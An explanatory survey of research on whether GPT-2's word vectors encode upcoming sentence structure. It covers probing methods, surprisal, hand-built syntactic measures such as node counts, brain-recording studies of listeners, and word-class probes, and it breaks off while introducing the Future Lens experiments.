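# Whether GPT-2's Word Vectors Encode Upcoming Syntactic Structure, and How the Claim Is Tested

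## GPT-2, its word vectors and the structure of sentences

GPT-2, published by the AI company OpenAI in 2019, is a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word. For each word of the text, it computes a series of vectors, which are long lists of numbers that depend on that word and the words before it. Linguists and neuroscientists have spent years studying what information these vectors carry. As expected, they carry information about the words so far. It is harder to establish whether they also carry information about sentence structure that has not yet appeared, such as a verb still to come or a clause that has begun and needs finishing, and the tests for this are easy to get wrong.

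### From a text to a vector

According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word from all the previous ones, over 8 million web pages. Nobody labelled the grammar in those pages, so whatever GPT-2 learned about nouns and clauses, it learned because it helps predict the next word.

A prefix is the part of a sentence read so far, such as "the dog bit the". The software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They used byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings their own tokens and builds rare ones from pieces. Their vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the model can take in at most 1,024 at once.

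Each token then gets a starting vector from a lookup table, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2, plus a second vector that marks its position. At this point "left" has the same entry in "the band left" and in "turn left". A stack of layers, 12 of them in the smallest model, then revises the vectors. Every layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between words. For the token at position i, attention computes a weighted sum:

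y_i = Σ a_ij · v_j, over all positions j ≤ i

Here v_j is a vector computed from the token at position j. The weight a_ij depends on how well the vectors at the two positions match, and the weights for one token add up to 1. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately, and the layer adds both results to the existing vector. Users can extract one vector per token from the starting step and one more from each layer, or thirteen per token in the smallest model, according to the *GPT-2* documentation from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and the software to run them.

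The condition j ≤ i in the formula means that the vector at each word depends only on that word and the words before it. Any information a GPT-2 vector contains about upcoming structure must therefore be a prediction from those words. The same test would show very little in a model like BERT, where attention runs in both directions, because the vector could get that information directly from the later words.

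The last step turns the final layer's vector h into probabilities. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, write it as

p = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN rescales the vector, the matrix W produces one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

From these probabilities comes surprisal, the field's standard measure of how unexpected a word is:

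surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | prefix)

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 on the transcript of a podcast. In one passage, a man sets up a camera and throws down cookies. After the words "to try to entice the", GPT-2 gave "monkeys" a probability of 0.82, which is a surprisal of 0.29 bits. A word with a probability of 0.01 would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. When a word spans several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals.

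GPT-2's layers produce contextual vectors, so "left" gets a different vector in every sentence. Older static vectors, of which GloVe is the usual example, are the same for a word wherever it occurs. Researchers often compare the two because a static vector carries a good deal of information about a word's grammar but none about the particular sentence. They also need a convention for combining the vectors of a word that is split into several tokens. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a common one, averaging the vectors of the pieces.

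GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The original paper understated their parameter counts, listing 117 million for the smallest, and OpenAI corrected the figures in a follow-up post six months later.

| Version | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 |

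OpenAI released the GPT-2 models one at a time because it worried about misuse. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported the release of the largest model that November.

All four models are tiny by 2026 standards, yet Hugging Face's *GPT-2* download page showed about 10 million downloads of the small model in a single month this year. It is popular partly because it is convenient. Anyone can run it and inspect every number in it, and researchers can build on a lot of earlier work. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of GPT-2 small, cites research tracing which components carry out particular tasks, along with open software for examining them. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) compares the small model to the white mice of biology and argues that findings on it transfer easily to most larger models. An experiment on planning,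 described below, suggests that this claim is optimistic.

GPT-2, especially the small version, is also a sensible choice for comparing a model with people, because its surprisal predicts how long people spend reading English words better than surprisal from much larger models does. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, still treat this as the consensus, though in one large eye-tracking dataset they found that GPT-2 medium predicted reading times better than small. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) describes the same trend, with surprisal predicting reading times less well as models get larger and more powerful. One suspected reason is that big models remember far more than a human reader can.

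### Phrases, dependencies and an ambiguous beginning

Linguists describe sentence structure in two main ways. Phrase structure groups words into phrases inside larger phrases. For "the dog bit the vet" the grouping is

(S (NP the dog) (VP bit (NP the vet)))

where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. Node counts, which tally the phrases a parser builds at each word, come from groupings like this one.

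Dependency structure links words directly instead of grouping them into phrases. In "The dog bit the vet", "bit" is the root, "dog" depends on it as its subject, and "vet" depends on it as its object. Each "the" depends on its noun. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of links on the path between them. "Bit" and "vet" are one link apart even though a word stands between them, while the two instances of "the" are four links apart.

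Both descriptions apply most naturally to finished sentences, but GPT-2 doesn't have the whole sentence until the last word. After "the dog bit the", a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a sentence have all begun, and none is complete. Each unfinished phrase is called an open node. The parse state is the whole partly built structure after a given word, including its open nodes.

Sometimes one prefix fits two parse states. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, use this example:

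"even though the band left the party"

On one reading, "the party" is the object of "left". The band walked out of the party, and the sentence still needs a whole main clause, such as "we kept dancing". On the other reading, the band simply left, and "the party" is the subject of the main clause, which still needs a verb, such as "went on". The same words have two structures, and each needs a different continuation. Replacing "left" with "performed" removes the ambiguity, because a party is not something a band can perform. A full stop after "party" is ungrammatical on either reading.

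### Three meanings of "upcoming structure"

In its weakest sense, "upcoming syntactic structure" means the grammatical class of the next word. After "the dog bit the", a noun or an adjective is likely and a finite verb is almost impossible. GPT-2's final vector almost has to contain this information, because the model computes its next-word probabilities from that vector alone, and adding up the probabilities of all the nouns gives the probability of a noun. A model that predicts words well will therefore predict their classes well too. This argument is incomplete, because many English words belong to several classes, tokens can be fragments of words, and the sum isn't a simple linear function of the vector. It also doesn't apply directly to earlier layers. Still, finding the next word's class in the final vector mostly confirms that the training worked.

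"Even though" at the start of a sentence commits the writer to a main clause, however long the first clause is. Tracking this commitment helps in training, since a model that lost it would give too much probability to a full stop at the end of the first clause. But the training objective doesn't require GPT-2 to store a parse state in the current word's vector. Attention can retrieve the cue from "even though" at any later position when it is useful. GPT-2 might also get most of the benefit of a real parse from a rough rule that sentences beginning this way tend to have a second clause.

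A word vector might also encode structure several words ahead, such as a relative clause that will begin four words later. Koyena Pal and colleagues took the most direct approach to this question in *Future Lens* (2023), where they tried to use a single vector at a single layer to predict what a model would output several tokens later. Training can encourage vectors to carry such information even though the error at each position concerns only the next token. Attention connects earlier vectors to later positions, so training on the errors at those positions also shapes the earlier vectors.

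Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this indirect pressure matters. They distinguish "pre-caching", where a model computes something useless for the next word because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", where whatever helps with the next word happens to help later as well. To separate the two, they trained networks of GPT-2 small's design from scratch, some normally and some with the training signal from later errors cut off. The normal network reached a loss (average surprisal per token, in natural-log units) of 3.28, and the cut-off one 3.40. A third network, which could use only the current token, reached 5.33. Removing pre-caching therefore lost about 6 percent of the reduction in loss that came from using context. They also trained a network only to predict the next word, while feeding it the normal network's vectors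 for earlier words. Its loss was 3.26, so pre-caching barely worsened the normal network's predictions of the next word.

These networks processed only 64 tokens at a time, which leaves little room for long-range planning. In a second set of experiments, on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching grew with size, so results on GPT-2 small may not hold for larger models. Even if the breadcrumbs explanation is right, a vector can carry information about a clause five words ahead without any pressure to plan for it. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed internal states into discrete codes and measured how much information the codes share with later output. They found that the planning horizon depends on the task, and that for locally syntactic material the shared information was concentrated near the next token.

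Hao and Kaiser (2025), in *Uniform Information Density and Syntactic Reduction*, trained a classifier to predict from GPT-2 small's final-layer vector at a verb whether a whole clause came next, as in "the boss complained (that) they were crazy". They used 236,504 verbs from recorded English conversations. The classifier's loss was 0.635 with no information about the verb, 0.491 with the verb's overall rate of taking clauses, 0.48 with a static GloVe vector, and 0.442 with the GPT-2 vector. Context helped, but the verb's overall rate alone accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement.

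### Decodable and used

Hao and Kaiser's classifier is a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from a language model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from the vectors, but not that GPT-2 uses it. A vector of 768 numbers can contain patterns that a probe detects but that later layers and the final matrix W don't use.

Eisape and colleagues note that the good accuracy of their own probes, which recover parse states, suggests that the structure is present in the vectors but doesn't show whether the model uses it to make predictions. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested whether models whose syntax can be probed more accurately also do better on tests of grammar. Probe accuracy did not predict their scores, even for subject–verb agreement, where one would expect syntax to matter most. To show that the model uses this structure, a researcher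 has to alter it in the vector, guided by the probe, and check whether the next-word probabilities change as predicted.

### Regression, held-out data and correlation

Researchers usually use linear regression to predict a number, such as a reading time or the signal at an electrode, from a word vector. The prediction is a weighted sum of the vector's entries, y ≈ β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₇₆₈x₇₆₈, with the weights chosen to minimise the squared errors. With hundreds of weights and only a few thousand words (the podcast has 5,113), the fit becomes unstable, especially because entries of a vector tend to rise and fall together. Ridge regression stabilises the fit by minimising the squared errors plus a penalty, λ(β₁² + … + β₇₆₈²), which keeps the weights small unless larger ones clearly improve the fit. The researcher chooses λ using only the training data.

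A regression's close fit to the data used to set its weights does not show that the word vectors encode sentence structure. With 768 words and 768 entries per vector, a regression without a penalty can normally match any set of values exactly, even random ones. Researchers therefore test it on words it was not fitted to. Kajikawa and colleagues divide their data into ten parts, fit on nine and predict the tenth, repeating this until they have predicted every part. Neighbouring words share a topic and a reader's momentary state, so a random split can put near-duplicates in both the fitting and the test data. Riccio and Maturo keep all the words of a text unit, such as a passage or an article, in the same part.

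The score is often the correlation r between predicted and actual values on the held-out words. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and its square gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling. An r of 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent. Because r ignores scale, predictions that are all half the right size score as well as perfect ones. As a control, Goldstein and colleagues shuffled the static vectors among the words of the podcast and ran the same regression on brain recordings; the correlation stayed around zero. A clearly higher value means that something in the vectors tracks the signal, but it could just as well be word frequency or meaning as syntax.

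## Hand-built measures of sentence structure

To test whether a vector or a brain signal tracks syntax, and not just word frequency or meaning, researchers need numbers that describe syntax. Traditionally, they draw a tree for each sentence and count something in the tree at every word. Psycholinguists devised these hand-built measures to estimate how much structure a reader builds at a word or has to remember after it. Researchers now also enter them into regressions alongside GPT-2's vectors and use them as baselines for probes. Some measures count a phrase before its words arrive and others only once it is complete, so the choice of measure matters a great deal when the question is about upcoming structure.

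### Node counts

The bracketing given earlier for "the dog bit the vet", (S (NP the dog) (VP bit (NP the vet))), contains four phrases. The node count at each word depends on the strategy of the parser, the procedure that builds the tree. *Language-specific neural dynamics extend syntax into the time domain* (Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues, 2025) defines three versions of this count.

A top-down parser builds a phrase just before the phrase's first word, so its count for each word is the number of opening brackets directly before that word. Two brackets open before the first "the", none before "dog", one each before "bit" and the second "the", and none before the last word, so the counts are 2, 0, 1, 1, 0.

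A bottom-up parser builds a phrase only when the whole phrase has arrived, so its count at each word is the number of closing brackets directly after that word. "Dog" completes a noun phrase. The next word to complete anything is "vet", which completes the second noun phrase, the verb phrase and the sentence. The counts are 0, 1, 0, 0, 3.

A left-corner parser builds a phrase as soon as the phrase's first part is complete. The first part of "the dog" is "the", so the parser builds that noun phrase at "the". The first part of the sentence is the noun phrase "the dog", so the parser builds the sentence node at "dog". It builds the verb phrase at "bit" and the last noun phrase at the second "the", so the number of nodes built at each word is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.

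Each set of counts adds up to four because all three strategies build the same tree and differ only in timing. The counts leave out word-class nodes such as "noun" and "verb", which would add one to each.

The number of open nodes after each word follows from the two bracket counts:

open(n) = open(n − 1) + top-down(n) − bottom-up(n)

The open-node counts for the example are 2, 1, 2, 3, 0. Tree depth is the number of phrases that contain a word, here 2, 2, 2, 3, 3. It includes phrases that end at the word, while the open-node count leaves them out, so the two differ only at "dog" and "vet".

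### Dependency measures

Dependency length is the distance in words between a word and its head, the word it depends on. In "The dog bit the vet", each "the" is one word from its noun, "dog" is one word from "bit", and "vet" is two words from "bit". "Bit" is the root, so it has no head.

This measure can include information from later in the sentence. "Dog" gets a length of 1 only because "bit" comes next. In "the dog that the boy trained bit the vet" it gets a length of 5, although a reader who has just reached "dog" has seen the same words in both sentences. To compute the measure using only the words read so far, a researcher has to assign each length to the later word of the pair.

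The psycholinguist Edward Gibson's dependency locality theory uses distance to estimate processing effort. In its simplified form, a word gets one unit of integration cost if it introduces a new thing or event, as nouns and finite verbs usually do. It gets another unit for each new thing or event between it and the earlier word it attaches to. In the short example nothing intervenes, so the integration costs are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. In the longer one, "boy" and "trained" come between "dog" and "bit", which raises the integration cost of "bit" to 3.

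The theory also includes a storage cost for structure that a reader is still waiting to complete. Isono and Kajikawa (2026), in *Syntactically-guided Information Maintenance in Sentence Comprehension*, compare two ways to measure it. One counts predicted heads, which are upcoming words that already have a link to an earlier word. The other counts the links themselves, called incomplete dependencies. After "the dog bit the", the missing word "vet" will complete two links, one to "bit" and one to "the", so there is one predicted head and two incomplete dependencies.

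| Measure | the | dog | bit | the | vet | When structure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down node count | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | just before a phrase's first word |
| Left-corner node count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | after a phrase's first part |
| Bottom-up node count | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | when a phrase is complete |
| Open nodes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | while a phrase is unfinished |
| Tree depth | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | at every word inside a phrase |
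| Distance to head | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | at the dependent, even if its head comes later |
| Integration cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | when a link is complete |
| Predicted heads | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | while a word is still to come |
| Incomplete dependencies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | while a link is still to come |

Counts of open nodes, predicted heads and incomplete dependencies come closest to measuring upcoming structure, understood as a parse state, because they track what is still required to complete the sentence. A bottom-up count includes a phrase only once it is complete, when nothing about its structure is left to predict.

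### Whether people build structure ahead

In *Predicting syntactic structure*, Ferreira and Qiu (2021) review the evidence that people anticipate grammar as well as words. A listener who hears "Those..." can expect a plural noun while having almost no idea which one, but anyone who expects the word "kite" also expects a singular noun. Syntactic expectations can also narrow down the words that meaning suggests. After "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a", the words "soar" and "glide" may come to mind by association, but only a noun fits.

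Proving that a person predicted something is harder. A quick response to a word may mean that the listener had prepared for it, or only that it was easy to fit into the sentence once it arrived. Ferreira and Qiu note that some researchers reject this distinction, arguing that a word can be easy to fit in only if some of its features were already active. Other researchers have looked for behaviour that comes before the word. In some experiments, people look at pictures while listening to a sentence, and their eyes move to an object well before the speaker names it.

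Several older models of human parsing include prediction. In a left-corner parser that Ferreira and Qiu describe, the word "cats" at the start of a sentence is enough to build a noun phrase, then a sentence, and then a verb phrase, before any verb appears. That version would count the verb phrase in "the dog bit the vet" before "bit" rather than at it. Two studies can therefore both report left-corner counts but calculate them slightly differently.

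### Two analyses of 24 Dutch listeners

Coopmans and colleagues tested which of the three node counts best matches brain activity. Twenty-four native Dutch speakers listened to three fairy tales (49 minutes and 8,551 words in total) while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains, a method called magnetoencephalography (MEG). The researchers drew a tree for each of the 791 sentences by hand. They fitted temporal response functions, which are regressions with a separate weight for each delay between a word and the signal, here from 100 milliseconds before the word to one second after it. They analysed only slow activity, between 0.5 and 4 cycles per second, because words that open or close several phrases tend to occur at about that rate.

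Every regression also included predictors for the sound of the speech, word onsets, word frequencies, and two measures from a Dutch GPT-2: each word's surprisal and the uncertainty about the next word. The researchers removed one node count at a time and checked how much worse the predictions became. This test is demanding because surprisal already reflects some syntax.

Each of the three counts explained brain activity that the other two didn't. Top-down counts had the widest effect, over much of the left hemisphere, with an average t-value of 5.49 in the main cluster. The left-corner cluster had a slightly higher average, 5.72, but covered only a small area where the temporal and frontal lobes meet. Bottom-up counts had only one cluster that passed the corrected threshold, around the main auditory area, with an average of 3.84. In three left-hemisphere regions that earlier work had linked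 to syntax, the response to top-down counts was stronger than to either alternative.

Phrases often end with a pause or a change of pitch, so an apparent response to the end of a phrase might be a response to the speaker's intonation. When Coopmans and colleagues added a measure of these spoken boundaries, the contributions of the bottom-up and left-corner counts shrank significantly, while the top-down effect remained. This fits the correlations in the stories, where boundary strength correlated at 0.34 with bottom-up counts and 0.04 with top-down counts.

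Coopmans and colleagues placed each count at the onset of its word, and the response to top-down counts peaked about 100 and 400 milliseconds later. This response could come from a listener who predicts phrases before hearing them, but it could also come from one who quickly notices that a phrase has started. A listener who recognises "the" can tell at that moment that a noun phrase has begun, without having predicted it. The researchers warn that the result doesn't mean the brain works from the top of the tree down, and that they can't separate the structure a listener holds in mind from the effort of building it.

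Slaats, Meyer and Martin (2024), in *Lexical Surprisal Shapes the Time Course of Syntactic Structure Building*, got nearly the opposite result, almost certainly from the same recordings. The number of listeners, their ages, the stories and the comprehension scores are identical, and they thank Coopmans, among others, for collecting data. In their regressions, bottom-up counts improved the predictions and top-down counts made them worse, though neither change was large. With GPT-2 surprisal among the predictors, adding bottom-up counts raised the average correlation between predicted and actual activity by about 0.0008, and adding top-down counts lowered it by about 0.0009, against a baseline of 0.114. Top-down counts worsened the predictions less when bottom-up counts were already in the regression.

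Several differences between the analyses could explain the reversal. Slaats and colleagues applied ridge regression to the signals at the sensors, while Coopmans and colleagues first estimated where in the brain the signals came from and then used boosting, which builds up the weights in small steps and stops when the error rises. Left-corner counts correlate strongly with the other two counts (0.74 and 0.80), so Slaats and colleagues dropped them. Coopmans and colleagues kept them and confirmed their results with separate regressions for each count.

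Intonation may also explain part of the gap. Slaats and colleagues controlled for the loudness of the speech over time but not for spoken boundaries, so pauses and pitch could account for some of their bottom-up effect. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to grade GPT-2 against any one node count as if it were the established signature of human parsing.

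Slaats and colleagues' main finding is that the brain's response to structure came later at unpredictable words. They split the bottom-up counts into two sets, one for words with above-median surprisal and one for words below it, and estimated a brain response for each. The high-surprisal words were also much longer, averaging 0.31 seconds against 0.19 when surprisal came from GPT-2, and longer words might take longer to process. The researchers therefore selected 4,556 words so that the two sets had nearly the same durations.

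The delay remained, at about 190 milliseconds with surprisal from GPT-2 and about 150 with surprisal from a trigram model, which uses only the previous two words. Two words of context are therefore enough to produce most of the effect. The response to word frequency, which the researchers used as a marker of word recognition, was not delayed. This counts against the idea that people were just slower to identify unexpected words. However, the delay varied a good deal between sensors. Before the matching for duration, splitting the words by surprisal predicted brain activity no better than splitting them at random.

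*Exploring the neural dynamics of probabilistic syntactic structure building* (Zhao and Brennan, 2026) reports preliminary results from electrical recordings (EEG) of people listening to *Alice in Wonderland* in English. Top-down counts again explained the most, with spoken boundaries and GPT-2 surprisal among the controls. This casts some doubt on Coopmans and colleagues' suggested explanation of the Dutch result, that a left-corner strategy is a poor fit for Dutch in particular. Dutch often puts the verb at the end of its phrase, so a left-corner parser can't build the verb phrase until it has heard the whole object, whereas English verbs come early.

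Zhao and Brennan also found that predictability affects mainly the size of the structural response. Responses to top-down and left-corner counts were stronger at predictable words, but peaked at around 200 milliseconds whether or not the word was predictable. They describe the bottom-up response as later but more pronounced when surprisal is low. This contradicts Slaats and colleagues if "later" means later than at surprising words, but not if it means later than the responses to the other two counts.

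What people listen to may also matter. Coopmans and colleagues cite two studies of spontaneous speech, one in English and one in Hebrew, in which responses were stronger to the ends of phrases or clauses than to their beginnings. Spontaneous speech is full of restarts and corrections, so listeners may have less reason to predict its structure.

### What readers keep in memory

In English, the number of predicted heads and the number of incomplete dependencies usually rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell which one slows readers down. The two can be separated in Japanese, where verbs come last and small markers show the role of each noun. After the Japanese for "professor (subject) student (recipient) book (object)", a reader expects one verb, such as "showed", that will complete three dependencies. If all three nouns carry the subject marker, the reader expects three verbs, as in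 "The professor said that the student thought that the book was fun".

Isono and Kajikawa argue that readers should keep in memory the words that help predict what comes next, and that they can use syntax to identify those words. In "The professor who supervises Alex will", both "professor" and "will" connect to the same upcoming verb, and both help predict it. The verb probably describes something professors do, and it has to be an infinitive. "Who", "supervises" and "Alex" are already connected to the words they depend on, and they help little in predicting the next word. On this account, reading should slow as either measure increases, with a larger effect for predicted heads.

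They tested this on 424 people reading Japanese books one short segment at a time. Predicted heads reduced the error in predicting reading times by 6.9 units, incomplete dependencies by 5.9, and the two together by 7.4, which was significantly better than either alone. In the same data, surprisal from a small Japanese GPT-2 reduced the error by 2.4 units, and word frequency reduced it by 331.9. The structural measures therefore capture something that GPT-2's surprisal doesn't, but both improve the predictions far less than word frequency does.

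When many heads were pending, 39 percent of readers slowed down significantly, but 12 percent sped up, as if they had given up on keeping track. Those who slowed down benefited more when the awaited word arrived, as one would expect if holding on to structure takes effort at first but helps readers predict later words.

The results for English were much weaker. Among 181 people reading English stories, neither measure was a significant predictor at first. Predicted heads became significant only when Isono and Kajikawa restricted the analysis to content words such as nouns and verbs, a step they label exploratory. Incomplete dependencies did not reliably improve prediction, and Isono and Kajikawa did not find the link between slowing down and benefiting later.

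### Predicting structure from earlier structure

The next value of a hand-built measure can be more or less predictable from the current one. In "the dog bit the vet", the number of open nodes goes 2, 1, 2, 3, 0. Counting how often a 3 follows a 2, or a 0 follows a 3, in a large collection of parsed sentences gives transition probabilities. Because these probabilities don't depend on particular words, they offer a simple model of what someone could predict from abstract syntax alone.

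Alessandro Tavano and Cosimo Iaia used such probabilities to study how much preceding context listeners use. Their conference abstracts, *Local context sharpens the neural representation of syntactic expectancies* and *Local Syntactic Structure Emerges in Predictive Neural Decoding* (2026), appear to describe the same analysis of public MEG recordings from 25 people listening to audiobooks. They computed seven measures in two groups. The memory group has tree depth, open nodes, dependency depth (the number of links between a word and the root) and one they call "last right". The integration group has closing nodes and two versions of dependency distance.

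They took transition probabilities for each measure, at five distances back in the text, from the Brown corpus, a million-word collection of American English from the 1960s. They then used ridge regression to predict the syntactic values from brain activity, the reverse of the direction used in the Dutch studies. The probabilities gave higher decoding scores than the raw values for the memory measures, but not for the integration measures. The advantage came mainly from the previous two syntactic items and was weaker or absent further back.

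Tavano and Iaia read this as a sharpening of local expectations about structure that is still open. The split between the two groups makes sense, since open nodes describe material a listener is still waiting for and closing nodes describe what has just ended. But the decline with distance may not reflect how far back listeners look. In any text, the structural state five items back is a weak predictor of the current one, so a probability based on it will drift towards the measure's overall frequency. The raw values and the probabilities are also different targets, and one may be easier to predict from MEG than the other.

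The 2026 abstract concludes that people and language models "radically differ" because the context for syntactic predictions is local in people and non-local in models. The analysis it describes doesn't include any measurements of a language model. GPT-2's attention can reach distant words, but that doesn't establish how much its predictions about structure depend on them. To test the claimed difference, someone would have to decode the same seven measures from a model's vectors, with the same transition probabilities at the same distances.

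### One grammar and one finished tree

All of these numbers depend on the grammar used to draw the trees. Linguists disagree about how many phrases a sentence contains, and a theory with more layers gives higher counts in different places. Coopmans and colleagues' trees include silent elements, such as an unpronounced object after "eat" in "what did you eat yesterday?". The researchers added the nodes for each silent element to the following word's count. They acknowledge that this fits badly with the top-down and left-corner strategies, which are supposed to build structure in advance. Node counts also ignore labels, so a noun phrase and a clause each count as one.

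The kind of tree used can determine whether a study finds an effect. The conference abstract *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain* reports that late brain responses, 0.8 to 1.2 seconds after a word ended, matched a code for dependency trees but not one for phrase-structure trees. Dependency annotation also omits some grammatical links. For example, the Japanese ending "-sika", meaning "only", requires a negative verb, but the standard annotation scheme doesn't record that link. Isono and Kajikawa therefore repeated their analysis without the 1,908 sentences that might contain such unrecorded links, and their results held.

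Hand annotation is practical for 791 sentences but not for a large corpus, so many studies use automatic parsers. Any mistakes the parser makes become part of the measure. *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* (2023), for instance, took its dependency trees from Stanford CoreNLP.

A deeper difficulty is that people and programs normally draw the tree after seeing the whole sentence. Coopmans and colleagues assume what they call a perfect oracle, meaning that their parser builds the correct structure at every word even when the words so far are ambiguous. On a common analysis, the first "the" in "the dog that the boy trained bit the vet" has a top-down count of 3, because the relative clause adds a second noun phrase around "the dog". In "the dog bit the vet", the same word has a count of 2. At that first word, neither a listener nor a model that reads from left to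 right has the information to determine which count is correct.

Bottom-up counts can also depend on words that come later. In "even though the band left the party", the count at "left" is 0 if "the party" is the object of "left". If "the party" instead begins the main clause, "left" completes a verb phrase, a clause and the "even though" phrase around it, so the count is 3. *Syntactic Structure Processing in the Brain while Listening* warns that features built from parse trees may contain information the listener hasn't yet received. One of the paper's feature sets includes only the parts of the tree needed to derive the words so far, but those parts come from the finished tree.

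This makes a probe's failure hard to interpret. If the probe can't recover the exact count from GPT-2's vector at "left", the vector may lack the structure, or the count may depend on a word that hasn't come yet. A fairer target would reflect every analysis that is still possible, weighted by how likely it is. Isono and Kajikawa point out that such weighting is not straightforward for memory measures, because an unlikely analysis doesn't necessarily take up less memory than a likely one.

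Zhao and Brennan are trying node counts based on a sentence's likely completions. They generate the completions with GPT-2, parse them, and weight the node counts by the completions' probabilities. This could remove the dependence on a single finished tree, but it would also tie the measure to GPT-2's own predictions, so it would no longer be an independent standard for judging what GPT-2's vectors contain.

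## Predicting the next word's grammatical class and later words from the vectors

Much of the search for upcoming structure in word vectors starts with predicting the next word's grammatical class or the identity of a word three places later. These are simpler targets than a node count because anyone can look them up in the rest of the text. A node count depends on a particular grammar and usually on a finished tree.

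### The basic test

A researcher runs a language model over a text, without training it further, and saves the vector for every word t at every layer. Each vector gets a label from the word k places later. In "the dog bit the vet", the vector at "bit" gets the label "article" for k = 1 and "noun" for k = 2. The researcher then fits a probe on part of the text, often one of the form

p(class of word t+k) = softmax(A·h + b)

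where h is the vector, and training changes only the matrix A and the offsets b. The score comes from passages that the probe hasn't seen. The researcher repeats all of this for each layer and each distance, so testing five distances in GPT-2 small takes 65 probes. The experiments in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) covered 20 distances, with linear probes on models trained on simple short stories.

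A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 40 percent of the next words are nouns, a probe that always answers "noun" scores 40 percent. Using equal numbers of each class makes chance accuracy 1 divided by the number of classes. A stricter baseline is the accuracy of predicting the label from the current word alone, since "the" already makes a noun likely in any sentence.

At distances of two or more, some success comes free with next-word prediction:

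P(class of word t+2) = Σ p(w) · P(class | w), over all possible next words w

Suppose the vector at "bit" gives "the" a probability of 0.6, and a noun follows "the" 80 percent of the time. A noun then has a probability of at least 0.48 of appearing two words ahead, even if the vector contains nothing specific about that position. A good score at k = 2 is therefore evidence that the vector encodes information about the word two ahead only if it is higher than the score from chaining predictions in this way.

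### Word classes in a German audiobook

Kölbl, Rampp and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models*, applied the test at k = 1 to Meta's Llama 3.2. They used the text of a German science-fiction audiobook and asked whether the next word was a noun, a verb, an adjective or a proper noun. They refer to the 3-billion-parameter version in their discussion but name the 1-billion-parameter version in their methods section. The 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per vector that they describe match the smaller version.

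They first measured how well the vectors separate by the next word's class, without training anything. Their measure, the generalized discrimination value (GDV), is in essence

GDV = (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes) / √D

where D is the length of the vectors, after putting all their entries on a common scale. It is 0 when the classes overlap completely and −1 when they are perfectly separate. Across the layers the GDV first rose and then fell, reaching its lowest value, and so the best separation, at layer 15.

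The classes already formed clusters in the starting vectors, before the first layer. Those vectors don't depend on context, so the clusters must come from which words tend to precede which classes, not from the particular sentence.

The trained probe supports the same conclusion. It scored above the 25 percent chance level, but its accuracy changed little from the starting vectors to the last layer. Only proper nouns became steadily easier to predict. Kölbl and colleagues, who plot the accuracy for each class but do not list the figures, suggest that predicting a name depends on the story's content. For the other three classes, about fifteen layers of context seem to have added little to what could be predicted from the current word alone. Hao and Kaiser found a similar result for English verbs, where how a verb is generally used accounted for most of what their classifier could predict.

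This is weak evidence that context doesn't matter, though, because the test was small. Adjectives were the rarest class, with 325 examples, so Kölbl and colleagues cut the other classes to the same size. That left about 910 vectors for training and 195 for testing. With roughly 49 test vectors per class, each class's accuracy has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points either way. The probe, which they describe as linear, has a hidden layer of 512 units and about a million weights, over a thousand for every training example.

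They also kept only the vector of each word's first token. Tokenizers split many long German words, and at the first token the model hasn't yet received the rest of the word. The vector therefore probably lacks some of the information that the full word and its context would provide.

The probe often confused nouns with adjectives. In the German equivalent of "We have picked up a ...", the next word could be "signal" or "strong", and in this book 80 percent of adjectives come before a noun. A vector that gives both classes a high probability is correct here, but accuracy counts only the top guess, so half of these cases are scored as wrong. Scoring the probabilities themselves, as Hao and Kaiser did, would avoid this problem.

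Kölbl and colleagues also recorded the probability that Llama gave to each actual next word, and it was much higher for nouns than for the other classes. Part of that difference may be an artefact of how they scored words with several tokens. They averaged the tokens' probabilities, although the probability of the whole word is their product. Averaging inflates the scores of long words, because their later tokens are easy to guess once the first is known, and nouns took the longest to say of the four classes.

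### Reading later words from one vector

The *Future Lens* experiments looked for specific tokens up to four positions ahead, rather than grammatical classes. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and is nearly 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New" and then "York". The experiments tested whether the vector at "in" already encodes "York".

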